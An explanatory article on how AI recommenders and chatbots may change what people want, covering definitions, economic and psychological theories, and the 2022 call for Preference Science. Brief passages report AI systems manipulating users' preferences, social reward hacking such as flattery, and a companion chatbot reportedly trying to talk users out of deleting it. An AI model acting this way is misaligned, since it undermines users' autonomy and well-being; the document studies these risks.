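# The multidisciplinary research agenda on preference change in the age of AI

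## What do "preference" and "preference change" mean here?

A preference is a person's liking or ranking of one thing over another, such as tea over coffee. Preference change is a change in what the person wants, rather than in what they do or believe. Philosophers, economists and psychologists argued about it long before recommendation feeds existed. It became a subject for AI research because many AI systems now learn from people's choices while also influencing them. In 2022, a group of researchers called for the disciplines to study that influence together.

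Suppose a woman watches one woodworking video a week on an app in March. By September, after six months of the app's recommendations, she watches three an evening. What has changed?

Perhaps only her options have changed. The app now fills her home screen with woodworking, and she still picks from what is on the screen. If she got back the screen she had in March, she would watch what she watched then. (Behavioural scientists call the setting in which a person chooses, including what appears and in what order, the choice architecture.) Or her beliefs may have changed, because she found out that the better channels teach repairs she can do herself, and she had wanted to save money on repairs all along. She may also have formed a habit of reaching for the next clip before considering whether she wants it. Or her taste may have changed, so that she enjoys watching someone cut a dovetail joint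 more than she did in March and would pick it from a full screen of alternatives.

The app's log of her viewing could look the same in all of these cases. Only the change of taste is clearly a preference change in the strict sense, meaning a change in what a person wants that would remain if beliefs, prices and available options stayed the same. Habits are harder to classify because a person can keep doing something out of habit without liking it, but can also come to like it that way. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which called for this research agenda, defines preference broadly enough to include some habits.

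Ordinary speech and much philosophy use "preference change" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) counts two kinds of case. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may lose that preference when she stops believing this, even though she still wants healthy teeth. Someone else tires of her favourite mustard and starts to prefer another brand, without learning anything new about either. Only the mustard case is preference change in the strict sense. Telling the two apart in practice takes specially designed tests, because in both cases the person just starts buying something else.

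### Choices, answers and states of mind

Economists have usually inferred people's preferences from their choices, without needing to ask them, and call these revealed preferences. In the simplest version, if a person takes X when Y was also available, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach in 1938 to avoid any reference to mental states.

The rule can mislead when the set of options affects the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She likes apples equally in both cases, but an observer who sees only what she eats would have to conclude that the orange made her prefer an apple to nothing.

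This dispute reflects a deeper one about what a preference is. Some economists still hold that a preference is simply a pattern of choice. On that view, the preferences of the woman with the woodworking videos change as soon as her pattern of choice does, and there is nothing further to find out. The opposing view, which philosophers call mentalism, is that a preference is a state of mind that helps cause choices, so choices are evidence of preferences, but sometimes poor evidence. Most worries about AI systems and preferences make sense only on something like the mentalist view.

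Researchers can instead ask people what they prefer. Preferences inferred from the answers are called stated preferences, and Franklin and colleagues associate this method with philosophy and parts of the social sciences. But people do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change the answer.

People often choose things that differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that Twitter's ranking algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, compared with a chronological feed, but did not give them what they said they wanted to see, particularly in politics. According to the study, ranking by people's answers might show them more material that reinforces what they already believe, which is a reason for caution about treating the answers as their real preferences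 and the clicks as a kind of weakness. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who designed news feeds for imagined users thought platforms keep counting clicks and likes because the counts suit the business, whatever the users value.

A third record, of what the system showed the person, matters as much as the other two. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) separated all three for a mobile news app, using six months of logs with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Users' declared interests matched their clicks better than chance but covered only some of the categories they opened most. The day's recommendation list contained the clicked article 11.29% of the time, compared with the 9.13% expected from that date's pool of articles. Many clicks came by other routes through the app. The app stored only the current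 version of each user's profile, so Park could not trace how anyone's declared interests had changed.

Psychologists more often study attitudes. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a politician, a brand or a policy, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. A desire motivates a person to get or do something. Someone can admire marathon runners without wanting to run. "Desire" is mainly a term in philosophy and psychology, where a desire has a single object and a preference compares at least two. Franklin and colleagues point out that people judge an object differently when it is presented alone than when it is beside an alternative. So if the woman gave woodworking videos three stars in March and gives them five in September, she would not necessarily now choose them over the football.

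Values, such as honesty or loyalty to family, are broader than preferences and usually more stable. Moral philosophers ask which values are worth having, while psychologists and sociologists survey the values people hold. A person can change many of her preferences about food, work or music without changing her values.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have wishes about their own wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she did not want it. The 2022 paper uses the term meta-preference for a preference about which preferences one has or will have, which philosophers have long called a second-order preference. Meta-preferences make it possible to criticise a want without relying on an outsider's opinion, because the smoker herself objects to it. They are not decisive on their own, though, because, as Franklin and colleagues note, a faint wish to be different should not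 automatically override a strong want.

A preference-change preference is a preference about how a preference comes about. A man may be glad that he came to love jazz because a friend kept taking him to concerts. He might object strongly to how he acquired the same love of jazz if an app had produced it by playing jazz underneath his podcasts, too quietly for him to notice.

### Recommenders, reward functions and human feedback

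A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, such as the posts in a feed, the videos on a home screen, or the products under "you may also like". It has far more items than it can show, so it needs some measure of which ones the user wants. It can't observe wants directly, so its designers have to choose a substitute.

The social network X has published enough of its system to show how this works. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the code X released in January 2026 gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking and reporting. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking, then adds up the results and sorts the posts mainly by the total. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*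 (2026) gives some weights from the version X published in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, with a lower weight of 5.0 for a reply.

Changing one of those weights can reverse the order of two posts even when what the user wants stays the same. In a made-up example, a user has a 2% chance of replying to an argumentative post, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it. For a pleasant post, the chances are 0.5%, 4% and 40%. Counting only these three actions, the argumentative post scores 0.33 on the 2023 weights and the pleasant one about 0.31, so the argumentative post ranks higher. If the reply weight is changed to 5.0 and the other weights stay the same, the scores become 0.16 and about 0.27, and the pleasant post ranks higher.

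*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, which includes likes, replies, clicks and watch time. Most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is a revealed preference, so it may not match what people say they like. The paper cites a 2018 statement by Mark Zuckerberg that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

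Platforms can also ask users directly ("Is this post worth your time?") or give them controls such as "see less like this". It is unclear how widely they do this. The 2022 paper describes systems that use people's ratings as widely abandoned, because ratings predicted behaviour less well. But at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues, staff from five of the seven platforms represented said they were already using survey questions about individual items. Few users ever see a survey, so the platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which makes the predictions a weak signal of what people would say, itself only an indirect measure of what they want.

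Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and score. The software acts, receives a number, and an algorithm adjusts it so that courses of action with high totals become more likely. The reward function is the rule that assigns the number. In the standard setup, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take as their starting point, training searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected value of

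R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where each s is a situation, each a is an action, and R is the reward for taking that action in that situation and ending up in the next one. For chess the designer can reward a win. For a system that serves a person there is no scoreboard, and the reward has to stand in for what the person wants. In recommenders that engineers train this way, the reward at each step is generally engagement. Because training maximises the whole sum, a video that earns nothing today can still be the best choice if it makes clicks likelier next month.

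Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer from a chatbot. Developers therefore learn the reward function from people's judgements, a method they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) lays out the usual steps. A language model that has already learned to produce text writes two answers to the same request, and a human evaluator marks the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They fit the scores so that

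P(evaluator prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward.

So the chatbot's training target is a prediction of which answer an evaluator would mark as better. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, even though the method treats one as a stand-in for the other. Inferring rewards from preferences also requires an assumption about how people compare options. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that under one common assumption, that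 people favour whichever stretch of behaviour collects more reward, even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the underlying reward function in several settings.

### What each discipline asks

Standard economic models take tastes as given, but some economists study endogenous preferences, meaning preferences that depend on the market, institution or system in which people choose. They have looked at how consumers imitate one another and how the pattern of production affects what people consume.

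Psychologists use experiments to study how attitudes change. Some of their evidence indicates that people come to like things because they have done them, as well as acting on preferences they already have. If this also applies to what people watch on screens, a feed that changes only what the woman watches may eventually change what she enjoys.

Philosophers want to know when a changed preference is the person's own. Someone who has learned to love jazz and someone whom an advertiser has worn down may be equally sincere about what they now want, so sincerity cannot show whether a preference is one's own. A related problem arises in decision theory, the study of rational choice, which for most of its history assumed that preferences do not change. David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli's *Preference Change* (2024) examines how a person can choose rationally when she expects to want something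 else later.

Machine learning researchers ask how an optimising system affects its user. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods generally model a person's preferences with a single reward function that never changes. If the system's actions help change those preferences, somebody has to decide whether to score the actions by what the person wanted before or by what she wants now.

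## What did the calls for a joint research effort ask for?

In March 2022, Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong proposed a new field called Preference Science. They wanted psychologists, computer scientists, economists, philosophers, lawyers and marketing researchers to work out together how AI systems change what people want and which of those changes a society should accept.

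The calls for joint research started from the fact that companies and governments already try to change behaviour, often openly. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Nudging means changing the choice architecture, or how options are presented, so that people choose differently without losing any options. A recommender system does something similar each time it selects what goes at the top of the screen. Franklin and colleagues argue that changing what people do also changes what they want, even if nobody intends it. The system learns what a user seems to like and changes what it shows her. She behaves differently as a result, which gradually shapes her tastes, and the system then learns from her new behaviour.

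The argument depends on an idea that Franklin and colleagues take from psychology, that what people do can change what they like. One of the articles they cite is "How actions create – not just reveal – preferences" by Dan Ariely and Michael Norton (2008).

### A broad definition

Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or unconscious, that "brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something". They deliberately kept the definition broad, because a narrow one would have excluded some of the disciplines whose help they wanted.

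This definition is too broad, though. Learning that a favourite café has failed a hygiene inspection fits it, because that is a mental process that brings about disliking, but only a belief has changed. Ashton and Franklin (2022) repeated their definition six months later in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, but called the term "preferences" "unconscionably vague". They admitted that researchers also use the term for beliefs, moods and psychological traits, and they left a finer set of definitions to a future project.

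The definition also covers likings but not rankings. A café owner who knows that a woman likes both tea and coffee still can't tell which she would order. People can also want something without liking it. A man may feel a strong pull to open an app that he stopped enjoying months ago. If the app produced that pull, it changed what he wants without bringing about any sense of liking. The definition therefore misses this kind of compulsive use, which is one of the things people worry about most with these systems.

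### The diagram, arrow by arrow

To show how preferences change, Franklin and colleagues drew a causal diagram that connects choice architecture, capability, behaviour and preference.

One arrow runs from choice architecture, the setting in which people choose, to preference. That setting includes other people as well as screens and shelves, and the authors distinguish two kinds of social influence, descriptive norms (what most people do) and injunctive norms (what most people prefer and value). On a video app, a view count gives information about a descriptive norm, while a star rating is closer to information about an injunctive norm.

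Capability, meaning what a person is able to do physically or mentally, can also change what that person prefers. Someone who learns to read music may come to enjoy pieces that used to sound like noise to her. The paper also cites research on how people avoid mentally demanding tasks, which suggests that people may come to prefer whatever takes the least mental effort.

Between preference and behaviour the influence runs both ways: people do what they prefer, and they come to prefer what they have done.

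Much of this comes from COM-B (capability, opportunity, motivation and behaviour), a model of behaviour change that Susan Michie, Maartje van Stralen and Robert West published in 2011. A man will cycle to work if he can ride a bicycle, has a bicycle and a safe road, and wants to cycle. Cycling then makes him fitter and perhaps keener. This feedback from behaviour was already part of COM-B. *Using the behavior change wheel to identify barriers to and potential solutions*, which applied the model to clinics in South Africa, describes it as a back-and-forth cycle between behaviour and the conditions that produce it. People who use COM-B generally want somebody to do something, such as follow a clinical guideline, and they care about motivation because it helps. In Franklin and colleagues' 2022 diagram, preference roughly takes the place of motivation and becomes the outcome to be explained.

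Borrowing COM-B creates a problem because the model has no separate place for belief. Capability covers knowledge as well as skill, according to *Institutional roles, structures, funding and research partnerships towards evidence-informed policy-making*, a study of Nigerian policy-makers. Motivation covers beliefs about what is desirable, according to *Applying the Behavioural Change Wheel to Encourage Higher Welfare Food Choices*. A change in belief can therefore be counted as a change in either capability or motivation. If an experimenter teaches people that fluoride prevents cavities and they switch toothpaste, she could record the result as capability changing preference without knowing whether anyone wanted anything new.

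The diagram makes hardly any predictions that could turn out false. It shows what may affect what, but not how strongly, how quickly or in which direction. If people's preferences change after a redesign of their feed, the result fits the diagram, but so does no change, because one can say that the arrow is weak in that case. Franklin and colleagues call the framework preliminary, and they ask for experiments without predicting the results. A prediction that could fail might concern people whose feed puts woodworking first for a month and then returns to its old order. One could predict that a month later they will still choose woodworking from a full screen of alternatives more often than people whose feed never changed, even when both groups believe the same things about it.

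### The requests

Franklin and colleagues made seven fairly distinct requests in their paper, though they did not number them. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues added an eighth.

1. A shared definition of preference that several disciplines can use. The authors offered their own and invited others to expand it.
2. A causal account of what changes preferences, which would draw on existing findings from all the contributing fields.
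3. Experiments with preference as the main dependent variable, meaning the outcome that the experimenter measures. Researchers would alter capability, behaviour or choice architecture under controlled conditions and see what happens to preference.
4. Simulations that use valid assumptions about how preferences change.
5. Work on meta-preferences and preference-change preferences, so that researchers can find out which changes people want and which ways of being changed they accept.
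6. Criteria for when changing someone's preferences is ethically appropriate and legally permissible.
7. Ethical and legal protocols for experiments that companies run on their users, with the ethics of user manipulation as a core part of engineers' formal education.
8. Training objectives for AI systems that allow for changing preferences, including changes that the system itself causes.

Some of these requests depend on others. Experimenters can't measure preference as an outcome (request 3) until they have settled what counts as a preference (request 1). Simulations (request 4) need the causal knowledge sought in request 2, because a simulated user's tastes change by whatever rule the programmer writes, and without that knowledge the rule would be a guess.

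Request 5 requires more than knowing the causes, because some users welcome the changes a recommender makes, as Ashton and Franklin point out in their paper on meta-preferences. They sort cases by whether a person likes something and whether she likes that fact about herself. A film she enjoys but wishes she didn't enjoy is a guilty pleasure. Exercise is what they call a guilty hatred if she dislikes it and also dislikes that fact about herself. They separate both from a wish about the future, such as one author's wish to start liking mushrooms because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that pushed the guilty film and one that slowly won the author over to mushrooms would both have changed what somebody likes, but the first might be working against its user while the second might be helping him.

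Their practical suggestion was that a system could ask for a user's consent before making a recommendation, if it could predict how the recommendation would change her. This would work much as film classifications warn people about a film's content before they watch it. They also saw that the system might get around this by influencing her meta-preferences until she agreed, though they did not know how easy that would be.

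Request 6 asks philosophers and lawyers for a test to distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. Franklin and colleagues draw these distinctions but don't provide a test. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) later proposed one legal rule, a ban on AI systems that purposefully distort people's preferences. Request 7 asks for protocols that apply to anything that amounts to a behavioural experiment, even a commercial one. It includes commercial experiments because companies hold the data on users and can change an interface quickly, so much of the evidence may come from their own staff.

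The eighth request came from machine learning. Carroll and colleagues cite the 2022 paper when they say it is unrealistic to assume that preferences are fixed. They add that few people had tried to drop this assumption, partly because the field had no clear formal language for changing preferences. They provide one with the Dynamic Reward MDP, a mathematical model in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function.

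### Other calls, before and after

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that software rewarded for clicks learns to modify its environment to get more reward. For a recommender, he wrote, that environment includes "the user's mind". Even if no one at the company wants it to, the system could get more clicks by making people easier to satisfy or by making them more predictable, since its job is to predict what they will click.

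Russell also proposed three principles for building AI that benefits people. The machine should aim only to realise human preferences, it should start uncertain about what they are, and it should treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that Russell knew preference change was a problem for this approach. If the machine influences behaviour, and behaviour shapes preferences, then part of what the machine learns about people is the result of its own influence.

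*The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), a companion to the call, addresses that difficulty. Ashton and Franklin say that Russell's remark about the user's mind prompted the paper. For example, a company may find that its recommender predicts clicks better than it did last year. The system may have learned its users' tastes or changed them to fit its predictions, and the click data do not show which.

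The companion paper also fills a gap in the diagram, whose four arrows would describe a supermarket shopper about as well as they describe an app user. A recommender adds a link from behaviour back to choice architecture, because what a user clicks helps determine what she sees later. Ashton and Franklin describe one form of this, popularity bias, in which a system recommends popular items more often and so makes them more popular.

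In a made-up example, two equally good videos start with 55 and 45 views. The recommender puts the one with more views in the top slot, and 70% of visitors click whatever is there, while the rest click the other video. After another 1,000 visitors, the totals are 755 and 345. An engineer who trained the next version on those numbers would conclude that more than two-thirds of users prefer the first video, although nobody's taste has changed. Ashton and Franklin add the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. If it applies here, users' tastes drift towards the videos the system already favours, and users become more alike and easier to predict. This is more testable than anything in the diagram, because researchers could measure whether users grow more alike. But when Ashton and Franklin returned to the claim about predictable users in their paper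 on meta-preferences, they cited simulations as support.

By 2025 the concern had spread from feeds to chatbots. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that people may come to feel they have a relationship with a chatbot, particularly once it remembers them and carries out tasks for them. They call for "socioaffective alignment", which means judging an AI system by how it behaves within the social and psychological situation that it and its user create together. A recommender influences people through what it shows them, but a companion chatbot might also influence them because they are fond of it, feel indebted to it or want to please it.

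Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for a system's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions for short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a higher rating, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Flattery is the obvious example. They also cite reports that the companion chatbot Replika tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Attachment may distort users' preferences and also the ratings that developers rely on to find out whether a system serves users well, since a user who has grown fond of a chatbot may rate it differently.

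Kirk and colleagues also add conflicts within one person. They ask whether a companion should give a user what she wants now or challenge her for the sake of what she will want in ten years. They also ask how she can keep her choices her own while the system helps to shape them, and how much of her need for company it should meet if that leaves her less practised at getting on with people. To think about these conflicts, they use a psychological theory on which well-being depends on competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging). The theory gives them a standard for judging a changed preference besides the preference itself. It also requires them to decide whose account of well-being to use, which a system that just follows preferences can avoid.

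Kirk and colleagues' research agenda overlaps with the 2022 one, in which Franklin and colleagues asked for simulations alongside experiments. But Kirk and colleagues want studies of "real (not simulated)" interactions in natural settings, because much of what researchers know comes from single sessions and relationships take longer to develop. They also ask for theory that can establish when an AI's actions have caused a change in a person, and for tools that would flag harmful patterns early and help users notice dynamics they would not endorse on reflection. Three years after the call for Preference Science, they found that AI's influence on people's preferences and identity had still received "surprisingly little empirical attention".

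### How good was the evidence in 2022?

Franklin and colleagues wrote as though it were already known that the owners of AI systems alter users' preferences for their own purposes, though this is a large part of what the new field was supposed to find out. One of their supporting claims was that engagement-driven recommendation promotes extremist content, for which they cited *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, a study of YouTube by Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues.

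The study used a crawler, a program that follows links automatically. In August and September 2019, the crawler entered 30 search terms on six topics: martial arts, fitness, firearms, natural foods, tiny houses, and "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson. For each term, it collected the first five results, then the top five recommendations for each of those, and so on for five layers, or up to 3,905 videos. Three people then rated the 100 most-recommended videos on each topic. A video scored 1 if it had no conspiratorial content, 2 if it claimed that powerful forces influence its subject, and 3 if it also claimed that those forces systematically distort the evidence.

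Among the guru videos still available, 47.5% scored 2 or 3, compared with 11.5% for natural foods, 9.6% for firearms and 3.0% for tiny houses. This order was close to the one Alfano and colleagues registered before collecting data, which counts in the study's favour. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.445, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The scale is also looser than the usual meaning of "extremist", so a sober documentary about tobacco lobbying could score a 2.

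Alfano and colleagues had no neutral baseline, so they could show that YouTube recommended conspiracy theories but not that it recommended more of them than some other system would have. They presented their work as an account of how radicalisation could happen, and left it to future research to find out whether actual users follow that path.

No real users took part in the study, so it is evidence about choice architecture, which is at the start of the causal chain that Franklin and colleagues described. The study did not measure what anyone did, believed or wanted afterwards. If a viewer had followed the recommendations and become convinced that a hidden group runs the world, the most obvious change would have been in his beliefs.

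## How can a changed preference be told from a changed belief or situation?

In principle, a researcher can give people the same options, prices and information and see whether they still choose differently. Information is the hardest of these to equalise, because people learn much of what they know about their own tastes from experience, and recommender systems determine much of that experience. Economists have argued for decades about whether choices would still differ under these conditions, and some doubt that they would.

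### The case for fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), argued that economists should explain changes in behaviour without supposing that tastes have changed. On their reading of the title, people don't argue about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, economists should therefore look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices.

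To find those prices, they treat a household as a small factory. People want things that they make for themselves out of goods, time and skill, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music. Stigler and Becker write the enjoyment of music as

M = M(t, S)

where t is the time spent listening and S is the listener's skill, which earlier listening and education build up. They call such skill consumption capital. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a novice gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of chamber music and an experienced listener gets two. If both value an hour of their time at $20, a unit of enjoyment costs the novice $20 and the experienced listener $10. She consumes more of it because it is cheaper for her, and her tastes are what they always were.

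With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces what Stigler and Becker call "euphoric capital", so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin. A user reluctant to give up euphoria therefore takes more of the drug while getting less euphoria. They predict that a tax will cut the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little and the use of beneficially addictive ones a lot. They treat advertising as a change in belief, because it persuades people, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of something they already wanted.

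Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they defend it as a working rule. They argue that changed tastes can explain any observation, which makes them "a convenient crutch" for economists. This complaint is fair, and it applies to the causal diagram in the 2022 call too. But unmeasured consumption capital can also explain almost anything. If a woman watches more woodworking than she used to, an economist can always say that her woodworking capital has grown.

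Part of the dispute is about what "prices" means. In the strict sense, a change in what someone chooses is a preference change only if it remains when prices are held fixed. If "prices" means only market prices, the skilled viewer's preferences have changed, because she now picks more woodworking from the same screen with the same information. They have not changed if the term also covers the private cost of a unit of enjoyment. Research on AI influence needs the market-price meaning, because otherwise a recommender could permanently change what someone chooses in every setting without counting as having changed their preferences.

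The choice of words also affects judgements about who is better off. If tastes are fixed, we can judge a life by the same standard before and after the change. Stigler and Becker can therefore conclude that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than he would be if somebody had stopped him. If his tastes have changed, his earlier and later selves may disagree about whether he is better off, and economics has no obvious way to choose between them.

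### The reply from endogenous preferences

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) says most economists treat wants as something people have before they enter any market. He compares this to Thomas Hobbes's image of men springing out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms. He thinks this approach leaves economists unable to predict or evaluate a policy that changes what people want.

According to Bowles, incentives change behaviour while they apply, but if an institution has changed people's preferences, those preferences should also explain what they do in other settings. A worker who helps colleagues only while her bonus depends on it has responded to an incentive, but if she keeps helping after moving to a firm that pays no such bonus, her preferences may have changed. To apply this test to the woodworking viewer, a researcher would look at what she borrows from the library or watches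 on a rival app.

The test is good at ruling out a changed situation but less good at ruling out a changed belief, because someone who has learned that joinery videos are good will choose them on the rival app too. Bowles also defines preferences so broadly that they include how a person interprets a situation, and some of those interpretations would disappear when the situation changed. He lists five ways markets and other institutions might shape preferences, such as the tasks they give people and the way children learn values, and concedes that few have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

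Stigler and Becker's complaint was that changed tastes can explain anything, so a good reply would be a theory in which tastes change according to rules. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, developed one. In their theory people adopt worldviews, and a worldview shapes how they judge their experiences. In an appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the choice of a new worldview α′ by someone who currently holds α as maximising

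(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′))

where z(α′) is what she would do under the new worldview and λ is the weight she gives to her present one. For example, a football fan gets 6 from football and would get 2 from woodworking as she is now. If she became an enthusiast she would get 9 from it. (The numbers are invented.) Becoming an enthusiast is worth 9(1 − λ) + 2λ to her, which beats 6 as long as λ is below about 0.43. So a person with a flexible outlook changes her tastes and a stubborn one doesn't.

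In this theory, λ and the payoffs limit how tastes can change. Stigler and Becker might still claim the theory as their own, since U never changes and ranks combinations of worldviews and actions instead of actions alone.

### Habits and the phone experiment

Gary Becker returned to the subject with Kevin Murphy in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their model gives each person a stock of past consumption, S. In a simple version with separate time periods, the stock follows the rule

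S(t+1) = (1 − δ) S(t) + c(t)

where c is consumption and δ is the fraction of the stock that fades in each period. Someone who watches ten hours a week, with half the stock fading weekly, has a stock of 20. After a week without watching it falls to 10. The person's utility depends on both c and S, and a larger stock makes her want more now. Becker and Murphy call the addiction rational because she foresees this and takes it into account. The utility function itself stays fixed, as Stigler and Becker recommended.

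In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for habits of this kind in phone use. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use. This group used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the control group. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

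Both groups then faced the same apps at the same price, so a difference in their situations can't easily explain the gap, unless people had deleted apps or rearranged their phones. But the gap shrank by over a third between the two unpaid periods, and at that rate less than two minutes a day would have remained after another twelve weeks. That is more like a fading habit than a settled change in what people want.

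The gap also doesn't show that people's wants changed even temporarily, because some people may have discovered that they didn't miss Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that habit formation could reflect learning or investment that benefits users.

The experiment also tested whether people act on what they know about habits. Allcott and colleagues announced the payments three weeks in advance. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have started to cut down at once, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. The participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the model implied for people who took full account of habit, and may have been zero. Yet they predicted quite accurately how their use would change after the payments ended.

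A separately randomised treatment let people set daily time limits on each app. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, and on average people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. From the two treatments together, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than 22 minutes because, in their model, each lapse strengthens the habit and so leads to more use later. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants had chosen to take part and were not a representative sample of American adults.

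### A worked example

In a made-up example with invented numbers, a large group of people spend 20% of their viewing time on woodworking in January. A researcher randomly gives some of them a recommender that favours woodworking and leaves the rest with an ordinary feed. By June, woodworking takes up 50% of viewing in the recommender group and is still at 20% among the others. The researcher then switches the recommender off and, for a week, gives everyone the same full menu, in random order, with the same descriptions.

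If the recommender only made woodworking easier to find, its users go back to 20%. If it helped them discover that they had always liked woodworking, they stay at 50% because they still know it, but they also stay at 50% if it gave them a new taste for woodworking. Comparing them with people on the ordinary feed therefore shows whether availability explains the change, but not whether users discovered an existing taste or acquired a new one.

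To tell whether the recommender created a taste or helped people discover one they already had, the researcher needs another comparison group. These people never had the recommender, but in June, before the full menu appears, they spend some time sampling every genre equally. If the recommender group merely learned about their tastes, the samplers should learn the same thing and also reach 50%. If the recommender created the taste, the samplers should stay at 20%.

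| If the whole rise came from | Recommender group | Ordinary feed | Ordinary feed, then sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Learning what one likes | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Changed taste | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the recommender group falls to 38%, the ordinary-feed group stays at 20%, and the samplers reach 29%. Then availability explains 12 points of the original 30-point rise and learning explains 9, which leaves 9 for changed taste.

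The split depends on how good the sampling is. A few hours of sampling may teach people less than six months of videos, in which case some of the last 9 points come from learning and the estimated change in taste is too big. Sampling could also make people like woodworking more, since familiarity can create liking, and that would make the estimate too small. The last 9 points could also come from habit, so the researcher should measure again some months later, when a habit should have weakened, as it did in the phone experiment.

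### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

The table also assumes that people who learn from a recommender learn the truth, but *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) suggests they may not. In its model, a consumer's tastes never change, but she doesn't know what they are and has to estimate them from what she consumes. A firm or platform decides which goods she consumes together, and therefore what she can learn.

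A bundle is any combination of goods, or of features within one good. The utility she gets from a bundle is

u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + ε

where each x is the amount of a feature, each β is how much she truly likes it, α is a known baseline and ε is random noise. She estimates the βs by least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. After each experience she updates by the rule

new estimates = old estimates + ω × surprise

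where the surprise is the utility she got minus the utility she expected. The weights ω depend on which features she has met together in the past. They determine which features get the credit or the blame.

A viewer might watch woodworking videos that all have the same cheerful presenter. (The numbers are again invented, with a baseline of zero.) She actually values the joinery at 2 and the presenter at 6, but one odd early experience of each has led her to think that both are worth 4. Every video with both gives her the 8 she expects, so even after a hundred of them she still believes that she likes joinery twice as much as she does. A single video of joinery without the presenter would be worth only 2 to her. If she had seen each feature alone only once before, that video would move her estimates to about 3.3 for joinery and 4.7 for the presenter.

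Della Lena and colleagues show that a platform that knew a user's errors in valuing features could deliberately stop her learning by choosing bundles in which those errors cancel. It could even make some errors worse, because when such a bundle turns out better than expected, she may raise her estimate of everything in it, including a feature she already overrates. A platform that doesn't know her errors can still slow her learning, most effectively by repeating the combinations she has met most often. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that popularity bias in recommenders works this way.

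People learn fastest when they try each good alone and equally often. Even then, with n goods, t experiences of equal size and noise of variance σ², the total squared error averages σ²n²/t. A consumer with twice as many genres to learn about therefore needs four times as many viewings to reach the same total error.

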